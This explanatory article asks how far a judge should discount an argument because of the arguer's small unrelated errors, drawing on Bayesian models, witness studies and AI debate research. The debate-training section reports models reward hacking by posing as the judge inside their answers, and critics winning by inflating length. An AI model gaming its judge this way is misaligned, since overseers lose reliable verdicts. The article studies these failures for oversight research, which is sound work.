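# When should judges discount an argument because of the arguer's minor, unrelated errors?

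## What does it mean to discount an argument because of an unrelated error?

A judge discounts an argument when they become less confident in its conclusion because of something they have learned about the arguer. The arguer is the person or AI system making the argument, and the judge is anyone who has to decide whether it is right, such as a juror listening to an engineer, a patient listening to a surgeon, or a manager listening to an AI model. Judges often cannot check the whole argument. A juror who catches the engineer in a small mistake may start to doubt the rest of the testimony, including parts unrelated to the mistake. Lawyers, psychologists and philosophers have all studied when such discounting is sensible. The question also matters to AI researchers, because one proposal for supervising very capable AI systems has two of them argue in front of a judge who knows less than they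 do.

Suppose a port official must decide whether to allow a new additive in the concrete of a sea wall. She has no training in chemistry, so she has two AI models debate the question. Model A argues that the additive makes the steel inside the concrete rust sooner, and Model B argues that it does not. Model A first calculates how much chloride the additive puts into each cubic metre, using figures from the product sheet, and the official can redo this calculation herself. It then cites a laboratory study in which steel bars rusted faster in treated blocks than in plain ones. Finally, it claims that blocks in a tank behave enough like a wall in the sea for the result to apply to both. Model A dates the study to 2019, but Model B correctly replies that it appeared in 2016.

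Nothing in Model A's case turns on the date. Should the official now be less sure that the additive causes rust?

### The argument and the arguer

She can doubt the argument because the blocks may have been too small, or the sea may be harsher than the tank. She can also doubt Model A, which may have misreported the study's result as well as its date. The wrong date gives her no direct reason to doubt the argument. It affects the conclusion only through her trust in Model A, and that trust matters only for the parts she has taken on Model A's word, which don't include the sum she did herself.

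A little probability makes this exact. Let C be the conclusion and U the statement that the steps she cannot check are sound, and take the steps she has checked as known. If the error has no bearing on C except through U, then

P(C | error) = P(C | U) × P(U | error) + P(C | not U) × P(not U | error)

and her confidence in C should fall by

[P(C | U) − P(C | not U)] × [P(U) − P(U | error)].

The left bracket measures how much the conclusion depends on the unchecked steps, and the right bracket measures how much the error lowers her trust in them. Suppose she would give C a probability of 0.9 if the unchecked steps were sound and 0.4 if they were not, and the wrong date lowers her trust in them from 0.8 to 0.7. Her confidence in C then drops from 0.80 to 0.75. If she could check every step, the right bracket would be zero and the wrong date would not affect her confidence in C.

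Probability theorists call this pattern screening off. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates it with a lawn sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise their estimate to 90%, and the fact that it is night no longer affects it. Similarly, a judge who can follow an argument completely can learn little more about it from the arguer's credentials or mistakes.

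Yudkowsky is right to say "little" rather than "nothing". A better-informed arguer is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and the strength of an inference can be hard to judge without years in the field. The official is also assuming that Model A has left out nothing important, which the official has not checked and could easily forget to check because the assumption appears nowhere in the text.

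### What a judge can check

Some arguments require much more trust than others. A mathematical proof that the reader works through line by line requires the least. *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran, 2009) calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert will come to believe the conclusion just by considering the steps. She can learn from such a proof even if she doesn't trust the person who gave it at all. She also doesn't need to worry that this person left out other facts, since a valid proof stays valid whatever else is true.

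Easwaran's contrasting case is the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers. To test a large number, one picks smaller numbers at random and runs a quick calculation with each. A prime passes every calculation, while a non-prime passes with at most a quarter of the possible picks and so has less than one chance in a million of passing with ten random picks. If an author publishes ten passing calculations, a reader can verify all ten but can't tell whether the author tried hundreds of picks and kept only the ones that passed, so the reader still has to trust the way the author chose them.

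The opposite extreme is an argument that reports evidence the judge has never seen. The official cannot see the blocks or understand the study, and has only Model A's word for what the researchers found. Most real arguments combine steps the judge can check with steps the judge must take on trust, and the mix depends on the judge as much as on the argument. A corrosion chemist could check most of what the official cannot, so the same wrong date should lower the chemist's confidence in the argument less. Mathematicians also have to take some steps on trust. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups runs to around 10,000 pages, and Easwaran notes that no one person has been able to follow all of it.

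### Slips and material errors

A slip is a small error that the conclusion does not depend on, while correcting a material error would weaken support for the conclusion. A judge can tell them apart by correcting the error and checking whether the argument still holds. Changing the date to 2016 does not affect Model A's argument, so that error is a slip.

But suppose the manufacturer changed the additive's recipe in 2018. A 2019 study could have tested the product now on sale, while a 2016 study tested the old recipe. The same wrong digit is now a material error, and the official should lower her confidence even if she trusts Model A completely. Whether an error is material doesn't depend on its size or the kind of fact involved.

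Applying the test takes some understanding of the argument, which a non-expert judge lacks. The official may not know that recipes change, or may believe Model B's hint that an old study must be out of date. So she can dismiss a material error or give too much weight to an immaterial one.

### Why the cause of an error matters

If the official does treat the slip as information about Model A, what she should conclude depends on how it came about.

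A careless arguer has the right facts but copies them badly, so the mistakes are in digits, dates and names, and they hurt the arguer's side about as often as they help it. If Model A was careless, the official should also recheck the product-sheet figures, but she has little reason to question its understanding of corrosion.

Ignorance tends to affect related claims together and leave others intact. Model A may have got the date wrong because it never had the study and was relying on a passing mention elsewhere. If so, its account of the result and its claim about tanks and sea walls may also be wrong, because both depend on knowing what the researchers did. Its arithmetic is probably fine.

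A dishonest arguer's false statements favour its own side and are concentrated where the judge cannot check them. An arguer has little reason to lie about a date that helps neither side and that an opponent can look up. But if the official had some other reason to suspect lying, finding ten more dates correct should hardly reassure her, since a competent liar would get those right.

*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares two formal models of testimony that differ in a related way. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source might as well be flipping a coin, so the listener should ignore its reports. Olsson and Angere's model also allows for "anti-reliable" sources, whose reports count as evidence for the opposite, like a used-car dealer's praise for one car over another. An ignorant source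 is more like the first kind, and a deliberately deceptive one can be like the second. When Collins and colleagues had people rate everyday claims before and after learning who made them, unreliable sources lowered belief below its initial level. So a judge who mistakes a careless arguer for a dishonest one may count good evidence for the other side, which is worse than ignoring it. The old courtroom maxim "false in one thing, false in everything" does not distinguish between carelessness, ignorance and dishonesty.

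### How AI debate works

The sea-wall example follows a design from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss. The central hope is that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

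Irving and colleagues give the example of a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater says the proof is wrong and names a lemma on page 1729 as the first mistake. The other defends the lemma, and they keep narrowing the dispute until it comes down to a single inference simple enough for the judge to check, so she doesn't have to take the conclusion on trust. For this to work, any evidence the debaters reveal must be genuine. Irving and colleagues compare debate without genuine evidence to debating a coin flip when nobody ever shows the coin.

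They also propose that exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments should be enough to win, even if the opponent gave several. That makes sense when both sides have narrowed the dispute to the point that decides it, because a flaw there is material. If the same rule were applied to a misdated study, Model B would win the debate.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with people in every role. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story and saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software highlighted as verbatim. Only these quotations could be relied on without trusting a debater. The researchers did not ask judges to punish every exposed falsehood as harshly as possible, because honest debaters make mistakes too.

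They compared debate with what they called consultancy, where a single expert argues for one answer without an opponent. The judge can question the expert, whose answer is wrong half the time. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. The chatbot isn't instructed to be wrong half the time, though, and some newer experiments drop that condition. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the consultancy has no critic, but no one has to argue for a falsehood.

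How much a judge needs to trust an arguer depends partly on whether there is an opponent. Consultants in the story experiment quoted more of the text per round than debaters did. Michael and colleagues suspect that this is because nobody was there to contradict a consultant, so an unsupported claim carried little weight. In a debate, a claim gains credit when a capable opponent fails to refute it. The official can likewise give Model A's account of the study some credit if Model B disputes only the date, because if Model B had read the study and the result were misreported, it could have raised a much stronger objection. This inference is only as reliable as Model B, and the official can't make it in a consultancy, where there is no opponent.

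The judge can also be an AI model, usually weaker than the debaters, which reads the transcript and picks a winner. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used human and AI judges on the same kind of story questions. A tool checked each quotation against the text and labelled it verified or unverified, and judges were told to trust only verified ones. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, while AI judges scored 76% and 54%. Debate helped AI judges less in the more recent *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), in which two copies of one model debated little-known technical subjects with no hidden text to quote from. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, and consultancy gave no gain. Among AI judges,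 one model improved by about six percentage points and another got worse by about the same amount.

### Training on a judge's verdicts

AI developers are most interested in using the judge's verdict to train the debaters as well as to answer a question. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. The reward can come directly from the judge. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a version in which a judge who is 75% confident in one side's answer gives that debater a small positive reward and its opponent a small negative one.

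Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model this way on competition-style mathematics. The model played both a proposer, which offers a solution, and a critic, which attacks it. A weaker AI judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the proposer, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge was told to decide only whether the final answer was right, so an error in the working that didn't change the answer was a slip. But Kenton and colleagues note that a judge that spots a flaw can no longer rely on the proposer's answer and may have to solve the problem itself, which is much harder than finding the flaw.

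During training the model receives the judge's score but not the truth, so whatever the judge tends to reward becomes, in effect, the definition of a good argument. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer with no critic, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. It had learned to insert remarks in which it posed as the judge or as a critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise describes models that learned to tailor their outputs to win over AI judges. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and that accuracy lasted. But in early runs with no word limit, critics also exploited the judge's preference for length, writing longer and longer attacks and winning almost every time.

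If the official marks Model A down for the wrong date, and judges like her do the same across thousands of training debates, looking for wrong dates becomes a good way for Model B to earn reward. Model A may learn to check its dates, or to stop giving any. Telling the critic to raise only material flaws may not prevent this. Kenton and colleagues instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws, and told others to make the strongest case against the proposer. Both groups were rewarded for turning votes against the proposer, and both ended up nitpicking in the same way.

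## How much should one small error lower confidence in the rest?

When the port official learned of the wrong date, her trust in Model A's unchecked steps went from 0.8 to 0.7. Those figures were only an illustration. To work out how far trust should really fall, a judge can use Bayes' rule, which in its odds form is

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

A probability of 0.8 is the same as odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. For a slip, it is how often competent arguers make slips of this kind divided by how often other arguers do.

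### Common slips and rare ones

Suppose an engineer tells a jury why a crane collapsed. A juror thinks there is an 80% chance that the engineer is competent. The juror also thinks that competent engineers get such questions right 90% of the time and other engineers 50%. The juror's confidence in the engineer's conclusion should start at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, or 82%.

The engineer now gives the wrong weekday for an inspection. If 20% of competent engineers and 40% of the others would make such a slip while testifying, the likelihood ratio for competence is 0.2/0.4, or one half. The odds of competence drop from 4:1 to 2:1, a probability of about 0.67. Confidence in the conclusion becomes 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.5, or about 0.77.

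Suppose the engineer instead remarks in passing that the newton is a unit of mass. First-year students learn that it is a unit of force, but the testimony doesn't depend on the remark. If 1% of competent engineers and 20% of incompetent ones would say this, the likelihood ratio is one twentieth. The odds that the engineer is competent drop to 1 to 5, and confidence in the conclusion drops to about 0.57.

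Both slips are unrelated to the crane, but one lowers confidence by five points and the other by 25. The size of the drop here depends only on the ratio between how often competent engineers make the slip and how often the others do. A slip that 2% of competent engineers and 4% of the others make would lower confidence as much as the wrong weekday, even though it is ten times rarer.

Even if the juror became certain that the engineer was incompetent, confidence in the conclusion would fall only to 0.5, because incompetent engineers are right half the time. It could go lower only if the juror began to suspect the engineer of deliberately arguing for the wrong answer. If a wrong weekday lowers confidence, getting the weekdays right must raise it, in this case from 0.82 to about 0.84. This rise is smaller than the drop after an error because most engineers get the weekdays right.

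All this assumes that the slip is evidence about the crane only because it is evidence about the engineer's competence. If a second slip is independent of the first, the juror halves the odds of competence again, to 1 to 1, and confidence in the conclusion falls to 0.70. But if the engineer copied both weekdays from the same faulty diary, the second slip barely changes the odds.

People find this kind of multiplication hard. Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch (2023), in *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*, asked 60 people to imagine that petty cash had gone missing and that employees had separately reported a theft. One employee, Chris, reports 95% of real thefts and another, Alan, reports 15%, and each reports a theft 10% of the time when none has occurred. Both reports favour theft, with likelihood ratios of 9.5 and 1.5, so starting from even odds, the probability of theft should be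 90% given Chris's report alone and 93% given both. Participants found the two reports together less convincing than Chris's alone, as if the weaker one had diluted the stronger. A judge who reasons this way could find a strong case less convincing because it includes a weak side remark.

### How much arguers differ

A judge can describe an arguer's reliability as the share of checkable claims they get right, from 0 to 1, and assign probabilities across that range. This is less crude than sorting engineers into competent and incompetent. The Beta distribution is a convenient way to assign those probabilities. Its two parameters, a and b, work like running counts of right and wrong claims. The average reliability under Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b), and a failed check adds one to b.

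A judge who starts with Beta(9, 1) has an average of 0.90. One failed check changes this to Beta(9, 2), and the average falls to 9/11, or 0.82. A judge who starts with Beta(90, 10) has the same starting average, but one failed check lowers it only to 90/101, or 0.89. In general, for a judge who starts with Beta(a, b), one failed check lowers the average by the starting average divided by a + b + 1.

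The first judge, using Beta(9, 1), expects arguers to typically differ from the average by about nine percentage points, and the second, using Beta(90, 10), by about three. In a profession that mixes excellent people with charlatans, a false claim helps to tell them apart, but where nearly everyone is right about 90% of the time, it is probably one of the 10% that anyone would get wrong. The second judge's numbers would also suit someone who has a long record of the same arguer's claims to set against one mistake.

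A passed check moves the first judge much less than a failed one, from 0.90 to 0.91. After one failure, she needs nine passes in a row to return to 0.90. The recovery is slow because of her high starting point, not because she holds a grudge. She already expected a pass, so a pass gives her little new information.

All of these figures concern claims of the kind she checked. If she caught the engineer misspelling a name, she should lower her estimate of the engineer's spelling, but lower her estimate of the stress calculations only to the extent that the two abilities are correlated. If arguers vary equally in both abilities and the relation between them is roughly linear, the second drop is about the first multiplied by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.3, an eight-point drop in one means a drop of about two and a half points in the other. With no correlation, the misspelling shouldn't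 change her estimate of the calculations. Someone has to measure the correlation in real people and papers, because probability theory can't supply it.

### Who went looking for the error

A judge also needs to know how the error came to light. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with a biased coin. It comes up heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and the two biases are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they had decided in advance to report those three flips whatever the results, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If they report every head and nothing else, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails.

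Errors in a long document work the same way. Suppose competent arguers get 2% of their claims wrong and other arguers get 5% wrong. If a judge picks one claim at random and finds it false, the likelihood ratio is 5/2, or 2.5, against competence.

Suppose an opponent searches 100 claims for errors and the judge learns only that at least one is false. The chance of that is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, for a competent arguer and 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99%, for the others. Almost any arguer would make at least one false claim in 100, so the likelihood ratio against competence is only about 1.15.

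If the judge learns that the search was complete and found exactly one false claim, the result should raise confidence that the arguer is competent. The chance of exactly one false claim is 100 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹⁹, or 27%, for competent arguers and 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹, or 3%, for the others, which favours competence by a factor of about 8.7. The table shows the effect on the juror's original figures, assuming that the conclusion does not depend on any of the 100 claims.

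| What the judge learns | Likelihood ratio | Arguer is competent (80% before) | Conclusion is right (82% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim picked at random is false | 2.5 against competence | 62% | 75% |
| At least one of 100 claims is false | 1.15 against competence | 78% | 81% |
| Exactly one of 100 claims is false | 8.7 for competence | 97% | 89% |

The same wrong weekday could be the false claim in every row. In the last row it helps the engineer because a competent arguer would average two errors in 100 claims and a less competent one five, so one error is fewer than the judge would expect from either. Three errors would still count slightly in the engineer's favour, and four would count against by a factor of about two. The length of the document matters as much as the number of errors. One error in ten fully checked claims counts against competence by a factor of 1.9, but a single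 error starts to count in favour of competence once about 30 claims have been checked.

But the 8.7 depends on the errors being independent of each other, and they often aren't. If the arguer took all 100 claims from one source that is either right throughout or wrong throughout, checking 100 claims is no better than checking one. Learning that at least one is false then counts against competence by the full 2.5. In milder cases, where one misread table makes five or six claims wrong, the correct claims reassure the judge less than the same number of independent claims would.

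The search also has to be thorough for a single error to favour competence. Finding exactly one error favours competence by a factor of 1.8 if the searcher notices half of the errors present, but counts against it by a factor of about 1.4 if the searcher notices only a fifth. A judge who knows that the other side went through everything and found one mistake can't tell which case applies unless she has some idea of how good that side is at finding mistakes.

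The result also depends on the searcher being honest. A friend of the arguer might find six errors and admit to one. An opponent has no motive to hide errors but may have time to mention only one, and if the judge can't tell whether it was the only one found, the figure returns to about 1.15. An opponent can also make errors up, so the judge has to confirm that the weekday was wrong before calculating anything.

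A selected check can be more informative than a random one. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compare random data with the highest values from a larger sample, and prove that selection always helps the decision maker for some distributions of the data and always harms for others. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker*, one of their questions is whether an examiner should choose questions at random or let the candidate pick favourites from a larger batch. A wrong answer would be more damning if the candidate had picked the question.

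People may not make these corrections well on their own. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment in which participants playing researchers could manipulate how they selected their samples. They did so largely as game theory predicts, but the participants who evaluated the results departed significantly from the predictions.

### When the worst an opponent can find is trivial

When Model B disputes only the date, the official can have some confidence in the rest of Model A's case. How much depends on how likely Model B was to find and raise a more serious error if there was one.

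Readers of reference letters often reason like this. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) gave students an application to study mathematics, with a letter that praised the applicant only for being punctual and trying to look smart. The letter lowered students' opinion of him when it came from a teacher who had taught him mathematics for the whole course, but had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. When the teacher had already praised his mathematics at length, the remark about punctuality raised their opinion.

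According to Harris and colleagues, a writer's silence about a quality is evidence against it when the writer would be more likely to stay silent if the applicant lacked the quality than if he had it. The tutor would probably not mention mathematics in either case, so the tutor's silence isn't evidence either way.

A trivial objection is the same thing turned round. Suppose that if Model A's unchecked steps were unsound, Model B would expose the problem with probability q, and that otherwise it would fall back on the wrong date. Hearing only about the date then multiplies the odds that the steps are sound by 1/(1 − q). The date is also a slip in its own right, and the official's fall in trust from 0.8 to 0.7 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.58. Altogether,

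odds after = 4 × 0.58 × 1/(1 − q).

If q is 0.2, her trust ends at about 0.74, still below where it began. If q is about 0.42, the two effects cancel out. If q is 0.8, her trust rises to 0.92 and her confidence that the additive causes rust rises from 0.80 to 0.86, so Model B would have done better to say nothing.

Many people draw this kind of inference, but not everyone does. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) describes an experiment in which two contestants could see five sticks hidden from a judge, and each could show the judge one. One contestant wanted the judge to decide that the sticks averaged more than five inches, and the other that they averaged less. The 723 participants first said which stick each contestant would show, and then played the judge themselves.

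Two thirds of the participants in Barnett and colleagues' study expected contestants to lead with their strongest evidence. When they saw a stick only an inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, their belief in that side fell from 50 to about 35 on a 100-point scale. Among the remaining third, it stayed at 50. The study didn't manipulate these expectations, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid. Still, the pattern fits the researchers' model, in which weak evidence backfires only when the listener expects the speaker to present their strongest evidence.

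q can be low because Model B doesn't understand corrosion, or because it learned from the same mistaken textbook as Model A, in which case neither will notice the mistake. Critics trained to find faults may search more thoroughly than a person would, but if a lesser fault would win the argument more easily, they have no more reason than anyone else to lead with the one that matters most.

This depends partly on the official. If judges are known to punish wrong dates severely, Model B has a reason to raise the date even when it has also found a serious flaw in the tank experiment, because the date takes one line to explain and the flaw takes three paragraphs. Then q falls, and a trivial objection no longer suggests that the rest is sound. Judges who overreact to slips lose information they could have had from the opponent's choice of objection. Barnett and colleagues mention a different complication,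 that speakers may hold back their strongest evidence to seem neutral.

The economists Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study whether competition brings out the truth when interested parties choose which verifiable facts to reveal. A sophisticated decision maker who is well informed about the relevant variables and what the parties want may not need competition, but competition is generally not enough for one who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. This is a problem for the official, who relies on an opponent because she herself is poorly informed.

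### Formal models of source reliability

So far we have assumed that the judge knows a claim is false. More often a claim only sounds unlikely, and she has to decide how much to doubt the claim and how much to doubt the person making it. Bayesian models of source reliability update both judgments together. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the two best-known models.

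In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable source is always right, and an unreliable one asserts the claim at random with probability a. If h is the judge's initial probability for the claim and r her initial trust in the source, then after the source asserts the claim,

new trust = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a].

Suppose a judge thinks a source has a 0.8 probability of being reliable, and assumes that an unreliable source would make a given claim with probability 0.5 whether or not it was true (a = 0.5). If the source makes a claim to which she had given a probability of 0.1, the model lowers her trust in the source to 0.44 and raises her probability for the claim to 0.5. It seems right that a surprising statement should make the speaker less credible and the statement more believable.

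The model gives small errors too much weight. If the judge knows that a claim is false, h is zero, and so is the new trust. One wrong weekday would remove all confidence in the engineer, because a reliable source is by definition never wrong. As Merdes and colleagues point out, two contradictory reports from one source have the same effect when the judge considers them together. The remedy is to assume that reliable sources sometimes make mistakes. If they get even 5% of claims wrong, a known falsehood lowers trust from 0.8 to 0.29 instead of zero. This is still a large fall because an unreliable source is assumed to be wrong half the time.

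Erik Olsson's model assigns probabilities to a range of possible reliabilities for the source, usually with a Beta distribution. When the judge knows whether the claim is true, the model reduces to the Beta calculation above. When she doesn't know, she relies on her own opinion of the claim, trusting the source more if it agrees with her and less if it disagrees. An accurate arguer can therefore lose credibility by contradicting a mistaken judge.

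Merdes and colleagues ran simulations to see whether revising trust in this way helps. Each simulated judge received ten reports from one source. Some judges revised their trust after every report, while others kept it fixed at about two thirds. When the judges began with no idea whether the claim was true, those who revised their trust were hardly more accurate than those who didn't. They also failed to recognise consistent liars, because they began by mildly trusting the liar, came to believe the lies, and then heard more reports that matched their beliefs. Judges using Olsson's model did better against liars when they knew in advance how often such claims were true, though they still made many mistakes.

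These results are a problem for anyone who lowers an arguer's credibility because a claim sounds wrong. They are less of a problem for a judge who looks up a date and finds it wrong, since she can compare the arguer's claim with an independent fact. Judges may be tempted to rely on small errors partly because these are often the only claims a non-expert can check.

*Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) shows that trust in a source and the strength of its evidence multiply, which limits how far a partly trusted source can raise confidence in a claim. Suppose a judge trusts a source at 0.6 and treats it as a coin flip otherwise. Evidence that would settle the matter if it came from a perfect source can then raise the claim's probability only from 0.5 to 0.8. If a slip lowers her trust to 0.5, the limit falls to 0.75. If the evidence is weak enough that a perfect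 source would raise the probability only to 0.6, the same slip lowers the result by just one percentage point. A slip therefore lowers confidence most when the arguer's unchecked evidence would otherwise be strongest.

In one experiment, 97 sixth-form students judged arguments for claims such as "this drug is safe". Each argument cited either one study or fifty, reported in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Fifty studies in *Science* were more convincing than they would have been if the students had simply added the effect of the better source to the effect of the stronger evidence.

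Other experiments find that people revise their beliefs roughly as such models predict. In *Can a Bayes' Net approach capture intuitive use of sequential testimonies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and colleagues used a model that separates a witness's trustworthiness from their access to accurate information. It accounted for 87% of the variation in ratings of guilt in one study and 70% in another. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch report support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise their estimates of a source's reliability. A good fit shows that people reason somewhat like the model, but the probabilities they put into it may still be inaccurate.

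Jellema (2022), in *Eyewitness evaluation through inference to the best explanation*, argues that most of the difficulty in using probabilities is in estimating them. If a police report states that a robber wore a red shirt, the witness may have seen it clearly, misremembered it under stress or lied to frame someone, or the officer may have written it down wrongly. A judge has to compare such explanations to decide what evidence to look for and what it would mean. If 20% of competent engineers and 40% of the others would name the wrong weekday, a juror can use Bayes' rule to work out how much that mistake should lower confidence in an engineer. But the juror must first estimate those percentages by imagining how each kind of engineer would come to make the mistake. Jellema regards comparing explanations as compatible with using Bayes' rule, and holds that probability theory explains why the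 comparison is rational in the cases where it is.

### Does the arguer still matter once the judge has checked the argument?

The idea that argument screens off authority assumes a causal chain. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts believe it because they have come across those arguments. A judge who has the argument no longer needs the expert's belief as a sign that such arguments exist.

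Even when a judge finds every stated step of an argument convincing, the arguer's expertise still matters, because experts also know things the argument leaves out, such as counterevidence. An error that casts doubt on that expertise makes this extra knowledge less valuable to the judge.

Judges make mistakes when they check arguments, so an arguer's competence can still matter after a check finds nothing wrong. Suppose the steps of an argument are sound 95% of the time when the arguer is competent and 60% of the time otherwise, a gap of 35 percentage points. A judge checks the steps and finds no errors, but her check passes 90% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones. The probability that the steps are sound rises to 98% for the competent arguer and 82% for the other, which leaves a gap of 16 points. If her check passed only 1% of unsound arguments, the gap would shrink to less than a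 point.

So screening off comes in degrees, depending on how good the judge is at finding faults in arguments of this kind. The official can redo Model A's chloride sum almost perfectly, so a wrong date should hardly affect her confidence in that step. But she might read the whole laboratory study, follow every sentence and still miss that the blocks were too dry, which a corrosion chemist would have seen at once. She would feel that she had checked the study, and would have little reason of her own to suspect that her check was poor.

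## Do people and papers with small errors also make large ones?

A juror who trusts an engineer's stress calculations less because the engineer named the wrong weekday assumes that people who get small things wrong also tend to get large things wrong. Psychologists and researchers who study scientific papers have tested versions of this assumption. The psychologists show people a film of a crime and ask what happened, so they know which statements are false. The other researchers recompute published figures and look for other problems in the papers that contain mistakes. Neither group has measured how often a small error accompanies a wrong conclusion, which is what the juror needs to know, but some of their results come close.

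### Witnesses who change their account

In most witness research, the small error is an inconsistency between two accounts by the same person. Brewer, Potter and colleagues showed people a film of a robbery and interviewed them twice, two weeks apart (*Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy*, 1999). They counted direct contradictions between the interviews and measured how far the two accounts agreed in detail. No single measure explained more than 10% of the variance in overall accuracy, which corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Potential jurors, however, rated inconsistency as the strongest sign of inaccurate testimony.

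Accuracy about one kind of detail also did not predict accuracy about the others. A judge assumes that it does when one mistake makes her doubt the rest. Smeets, Candel and Merckelbach (2004), in *Accuracy, completeness and consistency of emotional memories*, had students write two accounts of violent film scenes. In both experiments, the number of inconsistencies was not significantly related to accuracy.

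Tests with simpler material seem to contradict this. In one experiment, 77 students looked at 60 pictures and then, at least twice, listed as many as they could remember. The more a student's lists differed, the less accurate the student tended to be on the items the lists had in common, with a correlation of −0.76. When 150 students did the same with 40 objects on a table, the correlation was −0.46.

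The results disagree less than they seem to, because a few extreme students produced much of the effect. Without them, the correlations shrink to −0.30 and −0.23. A correlation of 0.30 explains 9% of the variance, which is below the 10% maximum that Brewer and colleagues found. Both sets of results are compatible with a weak link for most people and a stronger one for the few whose recall changes a great deal. Even the weak link is fragile, since in the experiment with the table it was no longer statistically significant when the scorers accepted misspellings and synonyms.

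What people are asked to recall probably matters too. Listing pictures repeats the same task, so a student who writes down half-remembered items will be inconsistent and inaccurate throughout. But a witness to a robbery may have seen the robber's face clearly and barely noticed the car, so a mistake about the car is weak evidence that the description of the face is wrong.

### New details and contradictions

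Inconsistencies also differ in kind. For *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews* (2015), Krix, Sauerland and colleagues showed 84 German police students a two-minute film of a wallet theft. The students wrote one account about half an hour later and another after a week, and the researchers scored both against the film. They also asked 81 Dutch detectives, who averaged nearly 20 years' experience, to estimate how accurate the accounts would be.

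The table shows their results alongside those of an earlier experiment by Gilbert and Fisher. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* (Dianiska and Meissner, 2023) summarises that experiment. Krix and colleagues scored the second version of any detail that changed.

| Kind of detail | Accuracy, Krix and colleagues | Accuracy, Gilbert and Fisher | Detectives' estimate |
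|---|---|---|---|
| In both accounts, unchanged | 92% | 95% | 55% |
| Only in the first account | 86% | 93% | 38% |
| Only in the second account | 86% | 87% | 29% |
| Changed between accounts | 40% | 49% | 25% |

New details were nearly as accurate as unchanged ones. A second interview can include different questions, which can prompt the witness to remember more. The detectives expected new details to be about as unreliable as contradictions, often because they suspected that the witness had picked them up from the media or from other witnesses.

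In Krix and colleagues' experiment, the number of new details witnesses added in their second account had essentially no correlation with that account's accuracy (−0.03). All 84 witnesses added some, so a lawyer who looks for a late addition will find one whether or not the witness is accurate.

Witnesses who contradicted themselves more were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.50 between contradictions and accuracy. Part of this is automatic, because a witness who changes brown hair to blond must have been wrong at least once. With the contradicted details left out, the correlation was −0.32, which is the relevant figure for a judge deciding whether to trust the rest of the account.

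In practice −0.32 is a small effect. The second accounts contained about 124 details on average, of which about four contradicted the first account. If accuracy in the rest of the account varies between witnesses about as much as overall accuracy did, a witness with three more contradictions than average should be one or two percentage points less accurate about everything else, roughly 86% instead of 88%. Witnesses to the same short film didn't differ very much, so one mistake should barely change a judge's estimate, as in the profession where nearly everyone is right about 90% of the time. Real witnesses, who see crimes from different distances and in different states of mind, may vary more.

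CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, gives interviewers similar advice in *When does inconsistency matter*. It distinguishes omissions and additions, which can both be highly accurate, from contradictions, which are often wrong but may have an innocent explanation that the interviewer can ask for. It adds that an inconsistency in one part doesn't necessarily make the whole account false or the person generally unreliable. That is right, though the correlation of −0.32 suggests that contradictions are weak evidence about the rest of the account.

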